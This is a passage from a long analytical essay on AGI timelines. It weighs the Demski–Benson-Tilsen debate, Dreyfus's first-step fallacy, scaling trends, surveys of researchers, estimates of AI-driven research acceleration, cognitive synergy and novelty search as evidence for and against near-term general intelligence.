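0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

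Now suppose you were wrong about the 1%, and half of all systems without general intelligence could learn to converse fluently from enough text. The same calculation gives

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.09.

The same conversation now raises the probability only from 5% to 9%. The size of the increase depends almost entirely on how easily a system could succeed without general intelligence, and nobody has a good estimate of that when a task is new for machines.

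Demski agreed that something like this update was right. He had expected a computer that talked so fluently to have much more "actual understanding", and he was surprised and confused when it did not. But he saw another possible explanation, which was that fluent conversation and the other abilities do belong together but are not all arriving at once, much as the first aeroplanes and cars were poor versions of what came later. He used this idea for the shorter of his two scenarios. Under this explanation, the missing abilities should start to appear as similar work continues, whereas under Benson-Tilsen's they could stay missing for many more years.

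### The charge of retreat

The missing update can be abused, because whatever a machine does, a critic can say afterwards that it turned out not to need real intelligence. Demski worried that Benson-Tilsen was doing this, and compared it to the "god of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not yet explained. He said that with words as loose as "creativity", it is easy to pick out what AI has not done yet and decide that those things are the fundamental ones.

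He made the charge in an argument over a paper by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model on inputs and outputs of a function without showing it the function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Demski saw this as slight evidence that LLMs can form ideas not in their training data. Benson-Tilsen said the model had only attached a label to elements it already had. He wanted something more like what children do when they work out for themselves what a chair is and learn the word afterwards.

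A reader also asked Benson-Tilsen about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses an LLM to suggest changes to a program, tests each new version automatically and keeps the better ones. It found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications than before. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its results came from something other than laborious algebra. The reader did not think so, and Benson-Tilsen concluded that AlphaEvolve provided little evidence about AGI. Demski did not find AlphaEvolve surprising either.

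Later, a reader asked whether LLMs' contributions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind. "Very little", he replied, adding that the contributions were hard to evaluate. Proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting and go on to use. He would be alarmed if mathematicians began adopting many such concepts from LLMs, though he said even this might be possible without much progress towards general intelligence.

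That last remark gives some support to Demski's charge. If every achievement might turn out not to have needed general intelligence, no achievement can count against Benson-Tilsen's view.

His best defence is that he made his predictions before these exchanges. He had written that in the next few years LLMs probably would not, without help, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or do insightful science. He also predicted that they probably would not match the LLMs of the day with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have written 1,000 or 3,000 times, which makes the last prediction safer. He explained that he meant no LLM would match the leading models after training on about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40.

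Written predictions like these let readers tell whether a sceptic who doesn't update on a result is being consistent or has changed their standard to avoid updating. Before the result is known, the sceptic has to name something that a system with understanding would do and a system without it would not. Benson-Tilsen did that, though he warned that standard tests rarely measure what he cares about.

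### The first-step fallacy

Critics of AI were making a similar argument in the 1960s. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early, limited success as the first step towards the goal and assuming that more such steps would reach it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and pointed out that someone who has climbed a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing to climb.

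Dreyfus's main target was symbolic AI, in which programmers try to write down intelligence as facts and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) recounts how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed in the late 1950s that computers could work with symbols for things in the world as well as with numbers. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU later obeyed English-like commands about a simulated world of blocks. It looked as if researchers only had to combine many such small worlds and make them more realistic. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, announced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

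Then researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, but the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. A review of Dreyfus's work in The New York Review of Books found that small early successes had made the field overconfident.

Dreyfus quotes a defence of symbolic AI that closely resembles the claim that "no blockers remain". Newell and Simon wrote that the main evidence for their approach was that nobody had a specific rival account of how intelligence might work. In the 1980s, researchers revived a rival approach, neural networks, which Frank Rosenblatt had begun to explore in the late 1950s.

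Some first steps do lead to the goal, so calling something a first-step fallacy does not show that the goal is out of reach. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, as the early chess programs had done, on far faster hardware.

Neural networks are a harder case for the critics. In the 1960s Rosenblatt's machines were another limited success, and the approach then lay dormant for years, but today's LLMs descend from it. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, Dreyfus advised in 1965 that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence, and that researchers should aim at a partnership between people and computers. Researchers who took that advice would not have pursued Rosenblatt's approach. Dreyfus himself later welcomed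 the revival of neural networks.

Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI was strong because he had a specific reason for it. He held that common sense is mostly practical skill, which people can't write down as a list of facts and rules. Papert (1968), an early opponent, separated the empirical and a priori parts of Dreyfus's case in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. This distinction is useful for judging any argument of this kind, because renewed progress answers a complaint that progress has stalled but doesn't necessarily answer a reason why the method must eventually fail.

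Benson-Tilsen does have such a reason, as he points out that published text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. He also claims less than Dreyfus, who eventually said there was no reason to believe AI was making any progress towards its goal. Benson-Tilsen expects further progress and thinks current ideas will be somewhat relevant to AGI.

### Researchers who name what is missing

Benson-Tilsen says he cannot clearly describe the missing ideas himself, but others are more specific. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told an Nvidia conference in March 2025 that he was no longer very interested in LLMs and named four things that interested him more: getting machines to understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason and plan. These are abilities, and listing them does not show how many ideas are needed to achieve them. One discovery might provide several of the abilities,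 or planning alone might require five ideas. Anyone who took the list to be complete would also be making another "we just need X" claim.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal agents such as AIXI, said in the discussion of the dialogue that Benson-Tilsen had missed the best argument. He thought agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions, was the ability LLMs most clearly lacked. Claude had made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending-machine business, and Wyeth thought a high-school student would have done better. He suspected that serious research needs some of the same skills.

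Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He would not have been very surprised to see AI systems manage vending machines or drive cars soon, because he expected further training to bring out abilities the models already partly had. He did not think such success would show that AGI was near, or that its absence would show that AGI was far away. Both men doubted short timelines, but they disagreed about what was missing, so the same result could change one man's forecast without changing the other's.

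Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI systems completed realistic software tasks that take a skilled person more than 8 to 16 hours. Redwood Research reported in 2026 that AI systems could often do massive software projects, provided the results were easy to check. That comes close, but whether it satisfies his condition depends on how much realistic software work is easy to check.

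## The argument that finding the class shows a lot

People who expect AGI soon can accept most of what Benson-Tilsen says about solution classes and still think that researchers have made much of the progress needed. They claim that deep learning is not only a solution class but the right paradigm, which Demski defined in the dialogue as a body of concepts and know-how adequate to produce the result given reasonable time, talent and other resources.

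### Judging whether a paradigm is adequate

Demski's definition excludes Turing computation, which gives researchers no method for making their programs more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a laptop that writes and runs a random program every five minutes. The laptop would eventually produce an AGI, but he thinks we learn basically nothing from this.

The example also shows why the definition must include a budget of time and computing power. Writing random programs would be an adequate way to build AGI with unlimited time, but perhaps no method would be adequate with only one year and today's computers.

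Benson-Tilsen accepts two grounds for knowing in advance that a set of ideas is enough. One is having already built the thing, and the other is engineering knowledge like that of bridge designers, who can calculate whether a structure will bear its load before it is built. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what general intelligence requires. Failure would not settle the question either unless people fixed the budget beforehand, because supporters could always ask for another decade. Demski does accept a partial test, and will count it as evidence against deep learning if nothing extraordinary has happened by the time the rapid growth in computing power ends, around 2030.

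Until then, the case for adequacy has to be indirect. Its supporters argue that one general recipe already works in many domains, that laboratories found new methods when old ones stalled and can retry as often as they like, and that AI systems are starting to speed up the search for whatever is missing.

### One recipe for many tasks

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton described how programs built on researchers' knowledge of a task eventually lose to general methods. He meant search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience. Built-in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but progress then levels off. Sutton saw this in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

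Google DeepMind's game programs followed the pattern. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successors, including AlphaZero, learned without human games and played better. A later program, MuZero, did not need its designers to give it the rules.

The scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton's lesson. It holds that networks roughly like today's will become generally intelligent if developers keep increasing their size, data and computing power. Supporters point to the regular returns so far. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's score on this index has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train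 it, across many orders of magnitude. The paper estimates that ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points.

A regular trend in test results is good evidence about future test results, but weaker evidence that the recipe contains every idea AGI needs, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen gives about what tests measure. He also reads Sutton's lesson as leaving structure for researchers to discover, though only of a very general kind, such as how learning and feedback fit together.

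The game programs support his point. MuZero learned the rules of Go, but its designers supplied the procedure for searching through possible moves. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that similar programs play considerably worse without the search. The same reader cited IBM's Deep Blue to argue that hand-built parts can reach a particular goal sooner than a purely learned system, even if a learned system later surpasses them. Benson-Tilsen answered that this is plausible for narrow tasks such as chess, but that he expects the more general invention to be the easier route to a broad goal.

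### What surveys of researchers measure

One much-quoted survey seems to show that most researchers reject the scaling hypothesis. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published it with a panel report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

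Press reports often changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about scaling up large language models. The original wording covers all current approaches to AI, so the respondents were doubting something broader. But they were judging only what would happen if people scaled up those approaches. The question didn't include adding new training methods, and it set no date or budget.

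The survey's respondents were 67% academic and 19% corporate, according to an online post by Teun van der Weij, so only about 90 of them worked in companies. Academic researchers have less reason to favour the companies' methods, but they also see less of the companies' unpublished work. The answers also predate most of the progress in reasoning models.

Demski could agree with the 76% without giving up his position. He would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by 2030 if the only change between mid-2025 and mid-2030 were larger training runs, by a factor he estimated at 568. Most of his probability came from expecting laboratories to keep improving their methods as well as scaling them up. The survey is strong evidence that only a minority of respondents believed in pure scaling, but it does not measure how many of them think deep learning is adequate in Demski's sense.

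### New methods when old ones stalled

Demski had started with a simpler argument. The first GPT model, from 2018, wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil. GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once. By March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had reached about graduate level. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level.

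Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people have already done often enough to leave plenty of examples.

His revised argument is that laboratories have raised this ceiling twice. With training on human feedback, the limit became people's ability to recognise a good answer, which often exceeds their ability to write one. In practice the limit is lower, because the people judging answers often work quickly and the network trained to imitate their judgements does so imperfectly. For tasks that a program can grade, reinforcement learning raised the limit again, to what developers can test, because a program can check a solution that no person could have found.

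The release of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, impressed Demski more than any other change. He had worried that the leading companies were too committed to making language models bigger to do anything else. He took o1 as a sign that they would change their methods when the old ones stopped producing progress.

Demski also described a suggestion from one of the people at the recorded conversation that language models could approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. A reader objected that this is far too much to expect, because everything provable in mathematics follows from a short list of axioms, and the closure of those axioms alone would include a proof or disproof of almost every famous open problem. Demski conceded that he should have limited the idea to conclusions a system could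 reach with a realistic amount of computation. With that limit, the argument again depends on how well the system searches. Even if systems could eventually reach many of these conclusions, that does not show how quickly they will get there.

Two changes of method in about two years are also a small sample. They show that the companies could innovate, but they came one after the other in a field where outsiders mostly hear about the methods that worked, and both started from a model that had already been trained on a huge body of human writing. Reinforcement learning also needs at least one success to learn from, so a model may learn nothing from a long and difficult task because it fails every time. A participant in the readers' discussion guessed in 2025 that the algorithms then in use were crude, giving equal credit to every step of a successful chain of reasoning, which would leave developers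 a good deal of room to improve them.

### The dam and the horses

Much of the disagreement is about whether to expect a trend to continue when its cause changes. Demski compared himself to someone watching water rise against a dam. The water was less than an inch deep for a long time, although it was rising exponentially. Now it is several feet deep, and he worries it will soon go over the top. His companion says that the top is very high and that the water has always been rising this way, but the dam doesn't look so tall to Demski. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed even about what the water level represented.

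Benson-Tilsen accepted the picture and added a second dam further upstream, representing the stock of human writing. The companies recently opened this dam, first a little and then completely, and the water released there explains the rapid rise. They cannot open it any further, so the recent rise is a poor guide to what comes next. Other streams have dams of their own, and he did not know how many there are, when people will open them or how many it would take to cause a flood. He agreed that this was dangerous, but thought it could not justify a probability of 60% within five years.

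Demski offered two replies. The water from the upstream dam might still be arriving, in which case progress would continue at the same pace for a while. Or that water might break another dam, because models that had thoroughly absorbed human knowledge might help people collect and apply existing research ideas. That would set off further progress even after models had learned all they could from human text.

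In his own comparison, Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two, then to four and eight, and predicts a horse-drawn carriage that can move a skyscraper. People did later build much more powerful vehicles, but they used several new technologies instead of horses. He thinks technological trends often look smooth because people keep finding new ideas as the old ones run out. On this view, a rising trend in vehicle power is evidence that people will find more ideas, but little evidence of what they can do with horses.

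Demski agreed with nearly all of this but not with its application to AI, where he thinks technique has mattered less than execution. If he is right, people who are already trying may need only a few years to replace the horses. Neither the horse analogy nor the dam analogy shows how long the replacement takes, so forecasters who use either one still need to estimate how many new methods of the required size the field needs and how often it produces them. Demski put the recent rate at about one every two years.

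### Unlimited retries

Demski's point that developers can fail and try again depends on a contrast with AI safety, where developers who overlook a danger in a superintelligent system may not get another chance. If a new model is bad at planning, they can try something else the following month, so they don't need a theory that predicts all the faults in advance.

The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, shows how small improvements can multiply. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average gain of a little over 4% each. Two of the most active contributors told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Those failures lost them only time. But everyone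 in the competition knew exactly what counted as success and could measure it within minutes.

Bagiński suspected that the faults had a common cause, which he called a latent generator. He meant only some abstract fact about current systems that explains why new faults keep appearing. Developers might be able to remove it by fixing individual faults, if after enough fixes the solutions together also cover all the faults nobody has met yet. But reaching that point might take more time and money than they have. Suppose a company starts with forty serious faults and fixes ten a year. If no new ones appear, it finishes in four years. If a common cause produces ten new ones a year as people try the model on harder work, it still has forty after four years.

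One reader blamed both the lack of continual learning and the inability to reason as deeply as required. Benson-Tilsen dismissed this explanation as another "we just need X". Bagiński thought the cause might be easy to identify but still very difficult to remove. Demski answered that developers might not need to identify the cause until very late, because each fault they fix also makes the AI system better at helping them fix the next. Bagiński found this argument somewhat persuasive but still thought such runaway progress rather unlikely.

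Retries are also more limited than they sound. Developers can run many small experiments at once, but a participant in the discussion estimated that a large training run takes several months and that a company does roughly one at a time. At four to six months per run, a company could do ten to fifteen in five years. If a fault appears only in the largest models, or only after months of use, that may not be enough attempts to find and remove its cause. The retry argument is strong when small, quick experiments predict what large models will do, but much weaker otherwise.

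### AI systems that speed up the search

Demski expected only one or two more changes of method before AI assistants made researchers much more productive. He reasoned that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 only if those changes, or scaling alone, produced assistants capable of major innovation. After considering how plausible this was, he lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%.

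The assistants would not have to be very creative at first. Demski thinks a major obstacle in AI over the past fifty years has been that nobody has combined the insights from thousands of separate papers into one system. A model that could search all existing research and turn it into good code would let people apply every good idea at once.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up research towards AGI but doubted that the speedup would be much more than a factor of two. Having ten times as much free time does not give a researcher ten times as many deep ideas. He also doubted that the companies were working on the right problems, asking, "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" Cole Wyeth objected more modestly that faster research might only offset slower improvement in computer chips.

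In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that an AI leads is also different from how much research has sped up.

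OpenAI announced the same month, in "Research acceleration", that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's researchers do use such systems. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, tracks what the company spent on AI computing, though not what it discovered. It shows the median OpenAI researcher using almost none in February and about $600 worth a day by late August.

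Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need direct evidence from inside the companies. Such evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff estimated that one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get. It also warns against assuming that AI must do all the research before a large acceleration can happen.

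Amdahl's law limits how much partial automation can speed up a job. If AI makes three quarters of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of the original time, so it goes about three times faster. Even if that three quarters took no time, the job would go only four times faster. To more than double the speed, AI has to save more than half of the total time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

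Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use a more exact concept, a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

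Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The estimate of the last quantity, based on Epoch's data, is 6.5. The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on Epoch's index has to increase research effort by at least about 15%.

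To see how close the field is to the threshold, the paper takes the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and treats it as the result of a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the paper considers even 9% very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be a little over 4% per point.

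Feedback below the threshold still matters. At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. In the simplest version of the model, each improvement then leads to another 0.56 times as large, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic and similarly concludes that progress can be rapid even when the feedback is too weak to amplify itself. The feedback can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

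The threshold is uncertain because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
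| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold as a result, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger and they cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

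The model also makes Benson-Tilsen's question about "not-the-thing" more precise. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities improve slowly. The feedback needs only the narrow ability, so it could accelerate without bringing AGI much closer. The feedback could also run out. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast, and AI may help most with well-measured problems like this. Some better algorithms may help only in larger models, and a shortage of computing power would then hold them back.

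Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers of this kind could plausibly remain poor at finding major breakthroughs. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions. But progress on a narrow problem could also help with others. For example, an AI system trying to raise a test score might discover how a model can keep learning efficiently after its training ends, which would improve its abilities far outside the test.

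## Why a half-finished solution can be hard to measure

People who expect AGI soon point to rising test results, and sceptics answer that the tests measure the wrong things. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested a reason why performance tests, however good, might not show how much of an AGI its builders have finished. They were working on OpenCog, a design that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning.

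Researchers can propose fairly obvious tests for a finished AGI, such as having a robot earn a university degree under the same rules as a human student. Tests for partial progress are harder to agree on. In the "coffee test", a robot has to walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect that engineers could build a special-purpose machine to do it. According to Goertzel and Wigmore, the only way to find out who is right is for many people to try very hard for a long time. In a 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel still considered measures of partial progress more controversial than tests of final success.

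### Parts that need each other

Their explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the idea that human-level intelligence depends on several processes helping one another. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) later defined two processes as having synergy if each can help the other when it gets stuck. For example, a planner that has run out of options might continue if memory supplies a similar case.

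Goertzel and Wigmore illustrated the problem with a hypothetical AGI that needs ten parts. With all ten it has human-level intelligence, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. Nobody had an actual list of ten parts, and Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that many different designs could work. Some might need seven parts and be nearly useless with only five.

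Synergy alone would make a half-finished AGI perform poorly, but the system might still perform better than anything else available. "Tricky cognitive synergy" adds the assumption that, for any given task, someone can build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten parts combined and does the task much better. Goertzel and Wigmore thought this plausible because a part that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they had found in their work on OpenCog. If they are right, special-purpose programs will outperform a half-finished AGI on every intermediate test.

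Brain injuries provide some evidence for synergy in people. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, because the areas have to work together. Psychologists can reliably detect that a patient has trouble planning, but find it very hard to tell which underlying process has failed. A test of an unfinished AI system could likewise show that something is missing without showing what.

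Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, restated the argument in the comments as a question about how a system's mechanisms map to its behaviour. If the mapping is smooth, engineers can get slightly better behaviour by changing the mechanisms slightly. Loosemore thought that for general intelligence the mapping is often rough. A slightly better system may exist, but its design may be so different that no series of small adjustments leads to it. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example where the 1,000 choices come in large blocks.

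Loosemore expected such traps inside the individual parts as well as between them. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, because evolution had presumably reached a region where the mapping is relatively smooth. Goertzel was more hopeful that careful analysis could produce a workable design.

### A worked example with ten parts

A system's performance can differ greatly from its completeness. Suppose a task succeeds only if all ten parts of a system do their jobs. A finished part works with probability 0.95, and the rest of the system covers for a missing part with probability 0.2. If the parts succeed or fail independently, a system with *n* finished parts completes the task with probability 0.95^*n* × 0.2^(10−*n*).

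| Finished parts | Share of parts finished | Success on the task | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 8 | 80% | 2.7% | 27 |
| 9 | 90% | 12.6% | 126 |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 599 |

Suppose a general design has ten parts, and adding all of them raises its success rate by 60 percentage points. The last two parts add about 57 of those points, although they are no better or harder to make than the first two. A special-purpose program that succeeds 10% of the time would beat every version of the design with eight parts or fewer. Someone who funded whichever system scored best would therefore drop the general design when it was 80% complete.

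Pass marks make the change look even more abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that if an underlying score rises smoothly but a test records only whether the score has passed a threshold, the recorded result will jump. With a pass mark of 50%, the system in the table fails with nine parts and passes with ten.

A tester who ran enough trials could still detect progress. Each finished part multiplies the success rate by 4.75, so the logarithm of the success rate rises in equal steps, and the tester can calculate it without knowing what the parts are. But this works only because the system sometimes succeeds despite missing parts. If the probability of compensating for each missing part were 0.01 instead of 0.2, a system with six of the ten parts would succeed about seven times in a billion attempts. If the system could never compensate for a missing part, its success rate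 would be zero until all ten were finished.

### An excuse for any failure

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two thirds of a brain. Developers whose project is making no progress can give the same excuse. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this objection and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous way to test their own work.

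If sound and hopeless projects look alike when half-finished, an outsider can't use poor results to tell them apart. Someone who gave OpenCog a 5% chance of being on the right path shouldn't lower that estimate because of poor results, but the hypothesis is no reason to raise it either.

The difficulty of measuring a half-finished solution does not excuse a lack of results forever, because a sound project should eventually finish. Suppose a project initially has a 5% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it has a 50% chance of finishing within ten years, and if it is hopeless, it will never finish. After ten years without success, the probability that it is sound falls to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%.

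Developers can also offer evidence other than a high score. Goertzel agreed in the comments that researchers can measure progress within a particular approach if they assume the approach is sensible. He thought the difficulty was finding a measure based only on what the system achieves, without knowledge of its internal workings. By his later definition of synergy, two finished parts should together overcome some obstacle that stops each of them alone. A developer could name such an obstacle in advance and test the pair on it. If one pair after another failed, the excuse that the system is unfinished would become less convincing well before the system was complete.

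Loosemore suggested that a system should also have to show how it learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a programmer could put in the finished skills at the start and have the system reveal them gradually.

### The steady gains of language models

Goertzel imagined a test of many different tasks, unannounced so that programmers could not prepare for them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on it until their parts were complete enough to work together. He then expected a large jump in performance, which he called the field's "Sputnik Moment", followed by steady progress. Later systems can help to check this prediction.

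Language models have improved more evenly than that. The best example comes from another exchange under the same essay, about the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text. Goertzel thought people could make moderate progress on the prize with tricks, but that dramatic progress would be extremely hard and there might be no feasible steps in between. Compression is closely related to prediction, because the better a program predicts the next word, the less information it needs to store about it. LLMs have since passed through many intermediate levels of text prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, in which models that needed fewer bits per character to compress text scored higher on the tests, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score.

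A defender of tricky synergy would have to stretch the hypothesis a good deal to count LLMs as the rivals it predicted, programs that pass the tests without being partly built AGIs. Goertzel and Wigmore assumed a simpler system for each task, but one LLM does an enormous variety of tasks, and few people would call it simple.

Steady averages can also hide sudden changes. If the worked example is extended to a test with ten kinds of task, where the first kind needs only the first part, the second needs the first two, and so on, a system with six parts would average 52% on the whole test, one with eight would average 66%, and one with ten would average 76%. The average would rise at a slightly slowing pace, while success on the last kind of task would go from 0.1% to 2.7% to 60%. A scorecard that expresses progress towards AGI as one percentage averages abilities in much the same way.

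Some abilities of language models did seem to arrive suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared once models passed a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. It also describes a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Accuracy gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When researchers looked instead at the probability a model gave to the correct words, the improvement was smooth and predictable.

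This reply resembles taking the logarithm in the ten-part example, and it has a similar limit. Researchers can measure the probability of the correct words only if they already know the correct answer. They know it for arithmetic problems, but not for scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Only the jumps bear on Goertzel's prediction. The gains of LLMs are good evidence against the strict version of that prediction, in which a system with missing parts can hardly do anything. They are weaker evidence about tasks on which every model still scores near zero, because scores would stay near zero for both a half-finished system and a dead end.

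### When a better score leads to a dead end

If the parts of a system work well only in combination, a promising but unfinished system would get a low score. A system can also get a high score by heading the wrong way. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* with a simulated robot in a maze.

A small neural network controlled the robot, which could sense the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The researchers improved the networks by simulated evolution, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. They compared three rules for deciding which networks to copy:

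- The first rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal.
- The second, called novelty search, rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, even if this took them further from the goal.
- The third gave rewards at random.

Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. The table shows how many runs produced a successful robot.

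| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | — |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. Once some robots had reached a dead end near the goal, any robot that turned back got a lower score, so the program tended to discard it. Under novelty search, robots that finished in the same dead end again scored low, and the program favoured robots that went somewhere else. Robots solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs even when they were rewarded only for finishing at a new distance from the goal, whether shorter or longer.

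The other mazes show the limits of the finding. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness always worked, although it took about three times as many attempts as novelty search. With two outer walls removed, robots could find endless new places to finish in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so their result shows that a sensible measure of progress can mislead a search, but not how often it does. They went further in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), where they proposed that most ambitious goals do not reveal how they can be reached.

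The experiment is 15 years old and used tiny networks, but it illustrates a general difficulty. The researchers could measure the straight-line distance to the goal without error, yet that distance was a poor guide to the length of the route. AI companies are in a worse position because they have no exact measure of the distance to AGI. However, they are less likely to get stuck in one dead end, because they use many tests and different laboratories try different methods.

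### Hidden progress inside a network

Sometimes researchers can see progress inside a network before its test results improve. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term "progress measure" in this field to work by Boaz Barak and colleagues in 2022. They studied an easier version of the earlier lamp-and-switches puzzle, in which only a few switches matter. A network can appear to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly get the answers right, while a suitable internal measure improves smoothly throughout.

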